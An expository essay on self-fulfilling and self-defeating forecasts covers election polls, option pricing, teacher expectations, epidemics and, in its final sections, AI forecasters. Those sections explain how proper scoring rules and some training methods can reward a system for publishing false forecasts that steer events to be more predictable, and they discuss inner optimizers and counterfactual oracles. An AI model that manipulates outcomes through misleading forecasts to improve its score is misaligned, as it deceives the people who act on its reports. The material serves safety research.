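Morgenstern recognised in 1928 that a forecaster with a monopoly has more influence than one with competitors. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure such influence for firms that run digital platforms. Let z(u) be what person u does now, and let z_f(u) be what they would do if the firm took action f, such as changing its predictions. The firm's performative power is

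the maximum over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where dist measures how different the two kinds of behaviour are, and E takes the expected value because behaviour is partly random.

In the election at the start of this section, let the distance be 1 if a voter switches candidates and 0 otherwise. A pollster who now publishes 50% could move the vote by 20 points by publishing 30% or 70% instead. If nobody switches in the opposite direction, the pollster's power is 0.2. Under the same assumption, a pollster who now publishes 30% could move the vote by 40 points by publishing 70%, so the power would be 0.4.

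Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can gain little accuracy by steering people's behavior, so it can do nearly as well by learning from existing data. In their model, a monopoly has the most power, and a firm's power falls when people have alternatives. Two firms offering identical services have none, because anyone can switch from one to the other. Competition would not protect voters in this way if ten newspapers all printed the same poll.

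To find a lower limit for a firm's power, researchers can measure the effect of any one action it could take. *Performative Prediction* describes an estimate for Google, whose search rankings depend on predictions of what users want. Experiments found that consistently ranking the top result lower could cut its traffic by as much as 66%. Suppose Google supplies 80% of a site's search traffic, 70% of that arrives while the site is in the top two places, and the effect is a fifth smaller than in the experiments, to allow for the second place. Google can then influence

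0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 66%, or about 30%,

of the site's search traffic. The shares are assumptions, but the calculation shows that a firm needs both a large audience and a strong effect on it. The measure says how far people move, and leaves open whether they are better off.

### Choosing what to publish

One standard, which underlies the 1954 proofs, is that forecasters should publish only forecasts that come true. People can then plan on the published figure, and anyone can check it afterwards. But the standard doesn't specify which forecast to choose when several would come true, and it allows the hospital to keep predicting 20% survival for patients it could have helped.

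A forecaster could follow a rule for choosing among correct forecasts, such as publishing the one closest to what would have happened without a forecast. This would stop the pollster from deciding who wins. But if a bank's depositors already expected a run, a forecaster following the rule would have to predict one, even though a credible forecast of 20 withdrawals would also be correct and would save the bank.

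The alternative is to steer towards good outcomes. The case for this is strong in the bank example, where everyone does better without the run and the forecaster doesn't have to publish anything false. It is much weaker in an election, where a pollster who steers overrides somebody's vote. Even a forecaster with good aims may lose the public's trust. An official who calls every bank sound may calm depositors, but only until an insolvent one fails.

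A platform can also steer behavior without aiming to benefit its audience. Hardt and colleagues suggest that a video platform could recommend addictive content to increase viewing, or reward creators for making consistent videos because the popularity of such videos is easier to predict.

A forecaster who doubts that publication will do any good can withhold the forecast, as Crum said he did at Harvard in 1929. But people then act on rumours or their own guesses, which may be worse. Anyone who has seen the withheld forecast can also profit from it at the expense of those who haven't. If a service normally publishes every month, a missing report may itself cause alarm.

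Withholding a forecast is easier to defend when it is temporary and has a purpose. In the trial that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend, some caregivers work without the model so that researchers can find out whether their patients do better or worse than patients whose caregivers use it.

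## How much people react to published forecasts

A pollster's power over an election depends on how strongly voters respond to published polls. The slope of the reaction function measures this response. A slope near zero can mean either that people ignore the forecast or that their reactions cancel out.

Estimating the slope requires at least two different forecasts of the same outcome, but researchers observe each outcome under only one. Comparing different elections doesn't help much, because pollsters forecast high vote shares for candidates who are popular anyway. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to see different forecasts, or look for an accident of law or timing that gave similar voters different information. In experiments, they can control the forecast but often record only what people say they will do. Natural experiments provide data on real votes, but usually only for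 comparing voters who had the information with voters who didn't, which gives at most two points on the curve.

### Polls and opinions

David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra (2014), in *Are Public Opinion Polls Self-Fulfilling Prophecies?*, came close to measuring the slope directly. They asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies in a national referendum. After some unrelated questions, each person read a figure for public support and then answered again. The researchers presented the figure as an average of the best polls, but they had chosen it at random between 20% and 80%.

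| Policy | Rise in support when the stated poll goes from 20% to 80% | Slope | 95% range for the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer troops in Afghanistan | 6.3 points | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.24 |
| More free trade agreements | 13.5 points | 0.23 | 0.08 to 0.37 |
| Public financing of elections | 3.5 points | 0.06 | −0.08 to 0.20 |
| All three together | 8.1 points | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.21 |

This is a mild bandwagon effect. If 60% of people would support a policy without a poll, and a poll showing a tie would change nothing, a pollster who published 60% would be wrong by only 1.4 points. A forecast of 61.6% would still be correct after people reacted to it.

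Free trade was the only policy with a clear effect on its own. Rothschild and Malhotra suggest that people are easier to move on an issue that cuts across party lines, but the gap between free trade and public financing is ten points with a standard error of about six, so it may be due to chance. Their comparison of firm and unsure respondents is better evidence. The same change in the poll raised support by about 19 points among people who had put their chance of supporting a policy at 50%, but made almost no difference among those who had answered 0% or 100%.

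The experiment measured views on policies, and a voter's long-held dislike of a candidate may be harder to change. Respondents also saw only one poll and answered immediately, so it is unclear whether the effect would have lasted a week. Another experiment, described on the European politics blog LSE EUROPP, found that people who saw a poll of others' opinions held much the same views as people who did not. On vaccination, there was some sign of a bandwagon effect among people who changed their minds about what others thought.

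Polls can move voters in opposite directions, and these effects can largely cancel out, so vote totals alone can make it look as if voters ignore polls. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues (2022) followed about 1,000 Polish voters from a month before the 2019 parliamentary election until after it. Switching to a leading party was associated with knowing little about politics, and switching to a trailing party with a concern for fairness. The researchers found the same pattern in simulated elections in which they varied these two factors.

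Whether published forecasts and early results help leaders or trailing parties also seems to differ between countries. Lammers and colleagues cite two natural experiments. In Brazil in 2018, technical faults made some people vote after the first results were out, and those voters favoured the leaders. In India, states banned the publication of polls at different times, and trailing parties did better where voters could still see the polls.

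### Forecasts and turnout

A forecast can also affect whether people vote. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) tested this with forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning, which news sites had made popular. These probabilities look far more decisive than vote shares. In an example by the statistician Andrew Gelman, a candidate polling at 52%, with a standard error of two points, has an 84% chance of winning.

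Westwood and colleagues showed 4,151 people a forecast for an invented Senate race. Those who read that their candidate would get 55% of the vote expected a vote share of 56.5% on average. Those who read the equivalent chance of winning, 87%, expected a vote share of 64.6%, a landslide. Nearly one in ten of those who saw only a chance of winning seem to have mistaken it for a vote share.

The researchers then paid 1,171 people to play a voting game. In each of five rounds, players joined a team and could spend $1 on a vote for it. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding, they saw a forecast with randomly drawn numbers. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the odds were 20 points away from even, and by 6.9 when they were 40 points away. Forecasts of the vote share had no detectable effect. Their estimated effect per point was nearly as large, but much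 less precise because the vote shares ranged only from 40% to 60%.

Lower turnout alone doesn't change who wins. Suppose 52% of citizens prefer candidate A, 60% of each side would normally vote, and a forecast of 90% for A lowers turnout by 6.9 points. If turnout falls equally on both sides, A still gets 52%. If it falls only among A's supporters, A gets just under 49% and loses. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no difference between players on the leading and trailing teams. Their case that forecasts may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 relies instead on the mostly left-leaning audiences of the websites that published them.

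Nate Silver, the best-known American election forecaster, said the paper should not have been published, because its respondents were underconfident. He had a point about the chance of winning, since people who read 87% put the chance at only about 70%. But the same people greatly overestimated the margin, and the margin may decide whether voting seems worthwhile. Gelman (2020), in *So What About That Claim That Probabilistic Election Forecasts Depress Voter Turnout?*, agreed with Westwood and colleagues about how people misread forecasts but remained unsure about turnout. Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar studies with Lucy Shen, replied that four of those studies, with a total of 854 people, showed no significant effect on intentions to vote. A member of the Westwood team answered that intentions are a poor test, since 93% of the team's survey respondents had said they would vote.

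Urminsky also argued that the effect is smallest in close races, where a few abstentions could change the winner, because the two kinds of forecast then give people similar impressions. The impressions differ a lot in lopsided races, but it would take a huge number of abstentions to change the winner. This is a good reason to doubt that forecasts often change winners, though it is weaker for a race like 2016, when forecasters gave Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning and several states turned out to be very close.

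Field experiments in real elections have found that polls have little effect on turnout. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that showed voters in 13 American states either the closest or the most lopsided recent poll for governor in 2010. The polls changed people's beliefs about the race, but official records showed no difference in turnout between the two groups. In 2014 the researchers mailed such polls to about 80,000 households and compared turnout in a sample of 1.38 million voters, most of whom received nothing. They could rule out an increase in turnout of more than 0.8 percentage points from receiving a close poll rather than a lopsided one.

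Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, found that closer polls raised turnout in Swiss referendums. They used daily counts of postal votes in Geneva for 52 referendums. When the final national poll was closer by one standard deviation, turnout was 0.4 points higher on each of the next three days. Some of the extra voters might have voted sooner than they had planned. But in a separate comparison of cantons, turnout over the whole vote was also higher where newspapers gave close polls more coverage.

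Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the American experiments missed such an effect because other news had made people's beliefs converge again by election day. Gerber and colleagues reply that their polls did not change immediate voting intentions either, although intentions have the weakness just mentioned.

The two designs also measure different things, because a postcard reaches one household while a published poll also reaches campaigns, reporters and friends. In Switzerland, political advertising increased three days after a close poll, too late to explain the first rise in turnout but early enough to add to it. The reaction function includes all these responses, so its slope can be steeper than any experiment on individual voters would suggest.

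### Voters who already know the result

The largest effects on turnout come from places where people voted after learning who had almost certainly won. Until 2005, French territories west of the mainland, in the Caribbean and the Pacific, were still voting when television announced the mainland result, usually to within a few tenths of a point. These territories have about 1.5% of the electorate, so their votes could rarely change the outcome. France has since moved their vote to the Saturday before the mainland votes.

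*Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compares French territories west of the mainland, where people voted knowing the result in 2002 but not in 2007, with territories further east, which had always voted before the mainland. Between those two presidential elections, average turnout rose from 46% to 65% in the west and from 55% to 64% in the east. The paper's main estimate is that knowing the result had lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points, though other versions of the calculation give 6 to 18.

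Saturday voting might have raised turnout by itself. To check for causes other than the exit polls, Morton and colleagues looked at parliamentary elections, where the mainland result doesn't decide who wins the local seat. Turnout there rose by an estimated four points, which was not statistically significant, but the standard error of five points is too large to rule out a fairly large rise.

They also report a bandwagon effect and call their evidence the best available, but it is much less convincing than their result on turnout. It depends on 60 observations, only 20 of them from after the reform, and those 20 from just two elections. Taken literally, the estimate implies that once western voters no longer knew the result, each extra point of a candidate's mainland lead was associated with a four-point fall in that candidate's lead in the west. The data also cannot distinguish people who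 switched candidates from people who stayed at home.

Mainland voters sometimes get early results too, from Belgian and Swiss media that French law can't stop. In *Exit Polls and Voter Turnout in the 2017 French Elections*, Grillo and Raiber (2024) compared turnout at different hours of election day and estimated that these reports lowered turnout by 1.1 points in the second round. The estimate depends on the comparison used, and in an earlier version of the paper they estimated a fall of 3 to 4 points. They also found signs of an underdog effect, which reduced the winner's margin by at most one point. The 1.1-point fall may be consistent with the 11-point fall overseas, because many mainland voters had already voted or never saw the foreign reports. If one voter in ten could still react, an 11-point fall among them would lower total turnout by 1.1 points.

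British general elections before 1918 lasted about two weeks. Constituencies voted on different days, and newspapers printed the results as they came in. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* covers eight of these elections. A seat that voted a week after polling began swung 1.65 points further to the eventual winner than it would have on the first day. That was enough to change the result in nearly a tenth of seats. The effect peaked after about eight days and then faded, and it was weaker far from London. Campaigning had largely stopped once voting began, so new arguments are an unlikely explanation. But these voters were reacting to real results, which they had more reason to trust than a forecast.

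### Prediction markets

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, now publish candidates' chances of winning continuously during a campaign. Before the 2026 U.S. midterm elections, Fortune (2026) described a worry that rich partisans could bid up a candidate's odds and that the opponent's supporters might then stay home. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) raises the same possibility, but it simulates traders and does not measure how voters respond.

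In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) argues that a market price can coordinate people because everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. The effect should be stronger when a price change lasts and when many different traders are behind it. Nechepurenko correctly notes that the thesis requires an estimate of how the outcome responds to the price (the slope of the reaction function), but does not provide one. Nechepurenko also claims that donors, party leaders and other elites respond much more than voters do. This is plausible, but one of the two studies cited for it, by Rothschild and Malhotra, tested only ordinary respondents.

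Studies of accuracy can't show how much people react to forecasts. A market might be accurate because its traders understood the voters or because the voters followed the market. Clinton and Huang (2025) examined more than 2,500 markets on the 2024 American election and found that 93% of those on the exchange PredictIt did better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, but these figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

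Traders seem to react to forecasts. On election night in 2018, Silver's site FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives because of an error in how its model handled partial counts. Westwood and colleagues report that PredictIt's odds on the Republicans then rose above 50% and that government bond yields rose by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. Some traders may have misread the same counts on their own, so the forecast may not fully explain these increases.

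The closest thing to a measurement of how voters react is an opinion survey. Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* (2026) reports that more than a third of likely voters would have less confidence in an election whose result differed from the market odds. This finding is about trust in the count after the vote, so it doesn't show whether odds change anyone's vote beforehand. A sensible next step would be to test that with an experiment like the voting game, using market prices in place of forecasts.

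### Option prices and growth forecasts

The best-known case in finance is a formula for the price of an option, the right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published it in 1973, the year the first large options exchange opened in Chicago. Robert C. Merton, whose father had coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy", developed the same theory. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, partly in work with Yuval Millo, traced what happened after the formula's publication.

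At first, option prices in Chicago often differed widely from the formula. Black then sold traders printed sheets of theoretical prices to carry onto the trading floor. They bought options priced below the formula's values and sold those priced above, which pushed prices towards the formula. Within a few years it fitted well. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) describes MacKenzie's distinction between a model that people merely use, one whose use changes what they do, and one whose use makes the world more like the model. MacKenzie put the formula's use in these years in the last group.

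The fit broke down after the stock market crash of October 1987. Since then, options that protect against a large fall have cost more than the formula implies when it is used with the same volatility for every option on an index. MacKenzie suggests that use of the theory may have contributed to this breakdown. Many large investors had been following a strategy derived from it, called portfolio insurance, which required them to sell shares as prices fell, and their selling may have deepened the crash.

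This history shows that traders used the formula and strongly suggests that their trading moved prices, but it can't show how much of the good fit was due to them. Trading also became cheaper and easier during the 1970s, which brought the market closer to the formula's assumptions and might have improved the fit anyway. There was no second exchange where traders lacked the printed sheets, so the two effects can't be separated by comparing exchanges.

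Beaudry and Willems (2022) used the International Monetary Fund's growth forecasts for something closer to an experiment. The fund sends each member country a team led by a mission chief, and some chiefs are consistently more optimistic than others. Their assignment to countries is close to random, so a country may get a more optimistic forecast for reasons unrelated to its economy. Beaudry and Willems found that overly optimistic forecasts led to economic contractions a few years later, apparently because governments, firms and households borrowed too much.

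A forecast of high growth therefore helped lower later growth. It might also raise spending at first, so the sign of the slope can depend on when one measures the outcome. The main doubt is whether the chiefs differ only in their forecasts. An optimistic chief may also recommend looser budgets, in which case bad advice would have caused part of the later contraction.

### Teachers' expectations and dropout scores

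*Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968) describes the most famous experiment on self-fulfilling forecasts, which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson ran in a Californian elementary school. They picked about a fifth of the pupils at random and told teachers that a test had identified these children as about to make rapid progress. After a year, those children had gained about four more IQ points than their classmates. Nearly all of the advantage was in the two youngest grades, at about 15 points in the first grade and 10 in the second.

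Critics soon objected that the test was unreliable for such young children and that some of the starting scores were impossibly low. In 1984 Stephen Raudenbush combined 18 such experiments, including the original, and found an average effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation, or one to two IQ points. The effect was larger when teachers had known their pupils for two weeks or less before hearing the forecast. Teachers who had already formed an opinion seem to have relied on that instead, like Rothschild and Malhotra's respondents with firm views. A 2005 review by Lee Jussim and Kent Harber also concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies occur in classrooms but usually have small effects, though possibly larger ones for pupils from stigmatised groups.

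These experiments measure the effect of a false, favourable forecast. Teachers' ordinary expectations are mostly accurate because teachers base them on pupils' past work, so a match between expectations and achievement is not evidence of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Wisconsin gives its schools a yearly statistical estimate of each pupil's risk of not graduating, so that staff can help those at high risk and prevent the predicted outcome. A 2023 study by Perdomo and three colleagues examined nearly a decade of this system and found that the predictions ranked pupils accurately by risk. To test whether the predictions affected graduation, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below the cutoffs between risk categories, who were nearly identical except for the label. The warning may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the data were also consistent with no effect.

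The comparison applies only to pupils near a cutoff, and a label might matter more for someone at much higher risk. But if the effect is close to zero, the system's accuracy is partly a sign of failure, as it would be for a medical model meant to improve treatment. Perdomo and colleagues argue that schools could target help about as well using a pupil's school and district, since dropping out depends so heavily on these.

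### Epidemics

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments and individuals did nothing. A week later the British government ordered people to stay at home, and the first wave killed far fewer than 510,000. People who later mocked the forecast overlooked its assumption that nobody would respond. That assumption also makes the estimate hard to check, because every country responded in some way.

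Crediting the forecast with the lives saved requires showing that it led to the lockdown and that the lockdown reduced deaths. Both steps are uncertain. British ministers might have ordered a lockdown without the forecast, since Italy had locked down a week before it appeared and they could see Italian hospitals on television. Another Imperial team estimated that restrictions had saved about three million lives in eleven European countries by early May. But in its model the team attributed the whole fall in transmission to government measures, although frightened people may stay at home without orders.

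Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone data to compare visits to American businesses that were close together but under different rules. Visits fell by about 60%, and legal restrictions accounted for only seven percentage points of that, so most of the fall was a response to something other than the law. People could have been reacting to forecasts, but they could equally have been reacting to the number of local deaths, which also affects forecasts.

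It is also hard to isolate the effect of an earlier forecast, made during the West African Ebola epidemic. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control estimated that, without more help or a change in behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million cases by the following January, including unreported ones. The whole epidemic ended with fewer than 30,000 reported cases. The United States had announced a large military relief effort a week before the agency published its estimate, although officials may have seen the figures earlier. Changes in burial customs and the model's assumptions could also explain part of the gap.

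### Where reactions are weak, strong or opposed

For most election polls, the evidence suggests the slope is small enough to ignore. If the figure of 0.14 for policies also held for candidates, a pollster who published 55% without adjustment would be wrong by 0.7 points. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of three points, and Westwood and colleagues cite research showing that true errors are often about twice as large as pollsters state. A slope this small also means that there is only one correct forecast and simple corrections lead to it.

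People react more strongly to forecasts when they have no settled opinion, when the news is close to certain, or when they can profit from acting on the forecast. The western French voters knew their ballots would change nothing, and the Chicago traders could make money by trusting the formula. People certainly react strongly to epidemics, but nobody has separated their reaction to forecasts from their reaction to the disease.

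Reactions are hardest to allow for when they work against each other. An election forecast may attract undecided voters to the leader but keep the leader's own supporters at home, and an economic forecast may encourage spending this year but cause a debt crisis later. The average effect measured in one country or year is therefore a poor guide to the effect in another.

An average can also hide a jump. Scriven thought that voters might react suddenly when a forecast crosses 50%, which could leave no correct forecast. Rothschild and Malhotra used thirteen levels of support, some below 50% and some above, which could in principle have revealed a jump, but they fitted a straight line to the answers. With 234 people, they had only about 18 for each level on each policy, too few to distinguish a jump from a gradual change.

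## What scoring for accuracy rewards in an AI forecaster

Developers can train an AI system to forecast by scoring its forecasts against what happens and adjusting it to score better. A well-chosen score rewards honest probabilities if the forecasts don't affect events. But if people act on the forecasts, the same score can reward a false forecast that makes events easier to predict.

### Proper scoring rules

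A scoring rule grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if no report has a better expected grade than the probability the forecaster believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Squared error, where lower is better, is strictly proper. If a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance, reporting 70% has an expected squared error of 0.21. Reporting 80% raises it to 0.22, because the expected error grows by the square of the 0.1 gap between report and belief.

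Another strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Developers of large language models minimise the negative of this score when they train a model to predict text.

Both rules reward honesty only if the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, when the theory was new.

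Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast P of the chance of a bank run, and publication makes the true chance 0.1 + 0.7P. The forecast is correct only if P = 0.1 + 0.7P, which gives P = 1/3.

| Published chance of a run | True chance after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.22 |
| 62.5% | 53.75% | 0.26 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

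The correct forecast scores worse than a forecast of either 0% or 100% for a run. Publishing 0% adds a penalty of 0.01 for the gap between forecast and truth, but it cuts the penalty for the event's own uncertainty from 0.22 to 0.09. A system that maximises its score will therefore publish 0%, even though the true chance of a run is then 10%.

The logarithmic score never rewards a forecast of 0%, because the penalty would be infinite if a run occurred. But it still rewards a dishonest forecast. The best-scoring report is about 4%, and when the forecaster gives it, the true chance of a run is about 13%.

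In this example the misreport happens to protect the bank, but a misreport can also leave a bank likely to fail. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* describes a bank whose depositors respond nonlinearly to the forecast, so that forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting probability of a run. Under squared error, the best-scoring report for that bank is 100%, which results in a run with a probability of about 95%.

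### How far the best-scoring forecast is from the truth

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, worked out how large such misreports can be. For a yes-or-no event under squared error, the result is simple. Let s be the slope of the reaction function at the best-scoring forecast P. If P lies strictly between 0% and 100%, then

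P − R(P) = s(P − ½).

The left side is the misreport. At the best-scoring forecast, moving slightly further from the truth lowers the score through added error exactly as much as it raises the score by making the event more predictable. The best-scoring forecast is too extreme if people follow forecasts, so that s is positive, and too close to 50% if they react against them.

If the public reacts more weakly, with a slope of 0.2, and the correct forecast is still one third, the best-scoring report is 27.8% and the true chance is then 32.2%. The misreport of 4.4 points is the slope times the distance from 27.8% to 50%. When the best report is 0% or 100%, the misreport can be smaller than this formula gives but not larger, so it is never more than half the slope. If a probability responded as weakly as support for policies did in Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment, where the slope was 0.14,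 a score-maximising system would be off by at most seven points.

The formula also shows that the best-scoring forecast is honest only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the correct forecast is exactly 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast for a randomly drawn smooth reaction function is almost never correct unless it lies at the edge of the possible range.

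They also simulated events with five possible outcomes and randomly generated linear reactions. Across 948 cases, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the truth was 0.10. A report that overstates one outcome by seven percentage points and understates another by seven is about that far off. Because the reactions were invented, the figure shows only that misreports need not be tiny when a forecast has substantial influence.

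Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for events with two outcomes, a designer who knows the maximum slope can choose a proper rule that makes the misreport as small as desired. Their rule makes the stakes grow exponentially with the forecast, so that misreporting further always loses more points than it gains. In the first bank example, one such rule makes 36.7% the best report, and the true chance is then 35.7%.

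However, this rule can get within one point only by penalising a small error over 100,000 times more heavily when the true chance is two thirds than when it is one half. Nobody would pay a human expert on such terms, and an AI system trained on them might learn almost nothing about events with middling probabilities. The paper proves that the stakes vary exponentially under every rule with this kind of guarantee. If several forecasts are correct, the rule also rewards the highest most, so with the bent curve the system would choose a 90% chance of a run over a 10% chance. The designer could reverse the rule to favour the lowest forecast, but would need to know in advance whether high or low was better.

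With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the misreport arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength. The penalty for misreporting has to be large compared with the gain from shifting the odds, and no rule can keep it large enough in every direction at once. When the slope is small, the smallest error that a designer can guarantee grows at least in proportion to it. Since most real forecasts have more than two outcomes, changing the rule is not a general solution.

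### Which training methods lead to steering

The system discussed so far picks the forecast with the best expected score, taking into account the forecast's effect on the event. A system that only fits its forecasts to outcomes behaves differently, even under the same scoring rule. Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson explain the difference in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*.

Suppose the system forecasts a 50% chance of a run, and this forecast makes the true chance 45%. One way to improve the forecast is to treat the 45% as fixed and move towards it. The true chance then changes too, and the process repeats until the two agree at one third. The other way is to work out how the score changes when the forecast changes the true chance, and to move the forecast in the direction that improves the score. This method lowers the forecast past one third to 0%. If the forecast starts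 at 70%, the first method still lowers it to one third, but the second raises it to 100%.

The first method uses a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat part of the calculation, in this case the chance of a run, as constant when computing the gradient. The gradient is the set of slopes that determine which way a training program adjusts a model.

Ordinary training on observed outcomes already includes this step. After each outcome, the program calculates how a slightly different forecast would have changed the score if the outcome had stayed the same. It does not calculate whether a different forecast would have changed the outcome. Repeated retraining also ignores this effect, so if either method settles on a forecast, that forecast is correct. In the terms used earlier, both methods search for stable predictions rather than optimal ones.

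Prediction markets with many small traders come close to the same result. Each trader has little effect on the price, and therefore on the event, so they gain more from being accurate than from trying to influence it.

Some other methods reward steering:

- Policy-gradient methods, a kind of reinforcement learning, have a system try out varied forecasts and make the high-scoring ones more likely. In the bank example, training would favour forecasts near 0% because few runs follow them. This can happen even if nothing in the program represents a depositor.
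- A system may learn to estimate the score that each possible forecast earns and then publish the one with the highest estimate. These estimates include the forecast's effect on the event.
- Developers may train many systems with different settings and keep the one with the best record. Each may have been trained with a stop-gradient, but the winner may be the one whose forecasts happened to make events more predictable.

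Whether scoring for accuracy rewards a forecaster for steering outcomes depends on the training data as much as the training method. A developer can use reinforcement learning on questions about last year's elections without rewarding steering, because no forecast made now can change those results. The incentive appears only when people read the forecasts before the scored outcomes occur.

A stop-gradient does not guarantee a good outcome, because when several forecasts would each prove correct if published, training may reach the one that predicts the bank run. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* still considers training with a stop-gradient safer than a system that chooses among those forecasts to improve its own score, and points out that an honest forecast at least gives people accurate information to act on.

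### Would a system trained on old data steer?

In 2019 the AI researcher Abram Demski explored this question in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, an informal story about a prediction machine. The machine's builders want accurate answers, and the worry is that they will get self-fulfilling prophecies. Demski connected the story to inner optimizers, which are search processes that training may produce inside a model and that may pursue goals of their own. A search for accurate forecasts could take into account the effects of publishing them, even though the training program ignored those effects.

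Some readers objected that such a machine would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, because training rewards better answers, not strategy. The analysis of stop-gradients supports this objection for the training process. It does not show what the finished model will do once people act on its forecasts, which never happened during training.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat a large language model as a predictor of text that the world might produce. Their argument centers on a model whose own forecasts could not have affected any outcome in its historical training data. Training therefore neither rewarded the model for allowing for such effects nor discouraged it from doing so. But the data do include people reasoning about how forecasts change events, and the model may extend that reasoning to its own forecasts.

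If the model then selects the forecast most likely to be accurate, it will tend to predict outcomes that are hard to prevent once it has published the forecast. Hubinger and colleagues warn that very predictable worlds are rarely good, because dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

The paper gives two reasons why people might bring about a bad outcome that a model forecasts. The model could favour futures that look good to readers but are not, especially if those futures are distant and complicated. People may also bring about an outcome they all dislike, because each does better by acting on the forecast, as when a forecast of falling share prices leads people to sell.

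The argument requires the model to take into account that people will read the forecast, predict how they will react, and choose among forecasts by their expected accuracy. Any good forecaster of social events must do the first two. The third is much less certain, because a model could predict people's reactions and then report the outcome it predicts, which would lead it to a correct forecast rather than the highest-scoring one. Hubinger and colleagues do not assume that models will generally maximise accuracy, but they consider it plausible, and dangerous if it happens. They are also unsure whether their description of a pure predictor fits models further trained on human feedback.

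### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

One remedy is to remove the feedback from the score. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle", where an oracle is an AI system that does nothing except answer questions. For each question, a random device decides whether people will see the answer:

1. Usually, the operators shut the system down with a score of zero and then read the answer.
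2. Occasionally, nobody reads the answer. An automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the answer by a proper rule.

The system can earn points only for forecasts that nobody reads, and an unread forecast can't affect the outcome. It therefore scores best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same thing with a causal diagram. No path in it leads from the real world that readers influence to the system's reward, so self-fulfilling prophecies earn nothing.

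A private forecast can become wrong when people make it public. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Once people read a prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. The correct public forecast for that company was 10.5, but the network's scoring did not reward finding it.

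Forecasting what would happen if nobody read the answer is useful for warnings, since people who ask what could go wrong hope to prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about questions on future risks. It also describes a version in which the unread answers occur only in the system's internal model of the world, so the operators never have to discard a real one. The accuracy of the forecasts then depends on how well that model represents a world without readers.

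Hiding answers also has practical drawbacks. If the operators hide one answer in a hundred, they can score only that one. They must also be able to settle the question without reading the answer, so they can score a forecast of whether a treatment works only if someone tries the treatment anyway. And they cannot put the same question to a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first would then score best by predicting what happens after people read the second one's answer.

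Hubinger and colleagues consider a similar approach for language models, in which the user describes a world where nobody looks at the model's output and asks what happens there. They are pessimistic about it. Ignoring a powerful predictor would be strange, so the model might infer that something else is wrong in that world, such as another AI system having taken control. Other predictors might also anticipate what the model would have said, and people might act on their predictions. They see more hope in asking about worlds without powerful AI systems, or about the past, which no forecast can change. But a model restricted to the past can't directly answer most questions people ask a forecaster.

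### Forecasts for each possible action

A forecaster can instead say what will happen under each action people might take in response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* illustrates this with an epidemic. Suppose that a government imposes social distancing whenever the published chance of many cases is above 50%, and that distancing always prevents them. Then no single forecast is correct, for the same reason as with the crowded bar. But the pair of forecasts "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government decides.

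This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the listed actions, so it suits a hospital or a ministry that makes one decision. It works poorly for a bank's depositors, because the "action" would have to be the combined choices of thousands of people, and whether they will run is what the forecast is supposed to predict.

Ordinary scoring may not produce correct conditional forecasts even where they exist, because nobody can check the forecast for an action not taken. In the paper's example, traffic is harder to predict on Route A than on Route B. A forecaster can announce a terrible jam on Route A so that everyone takes Route B. The forecast for Route B is then accurate, and nobody learns that the one for Route A was false.

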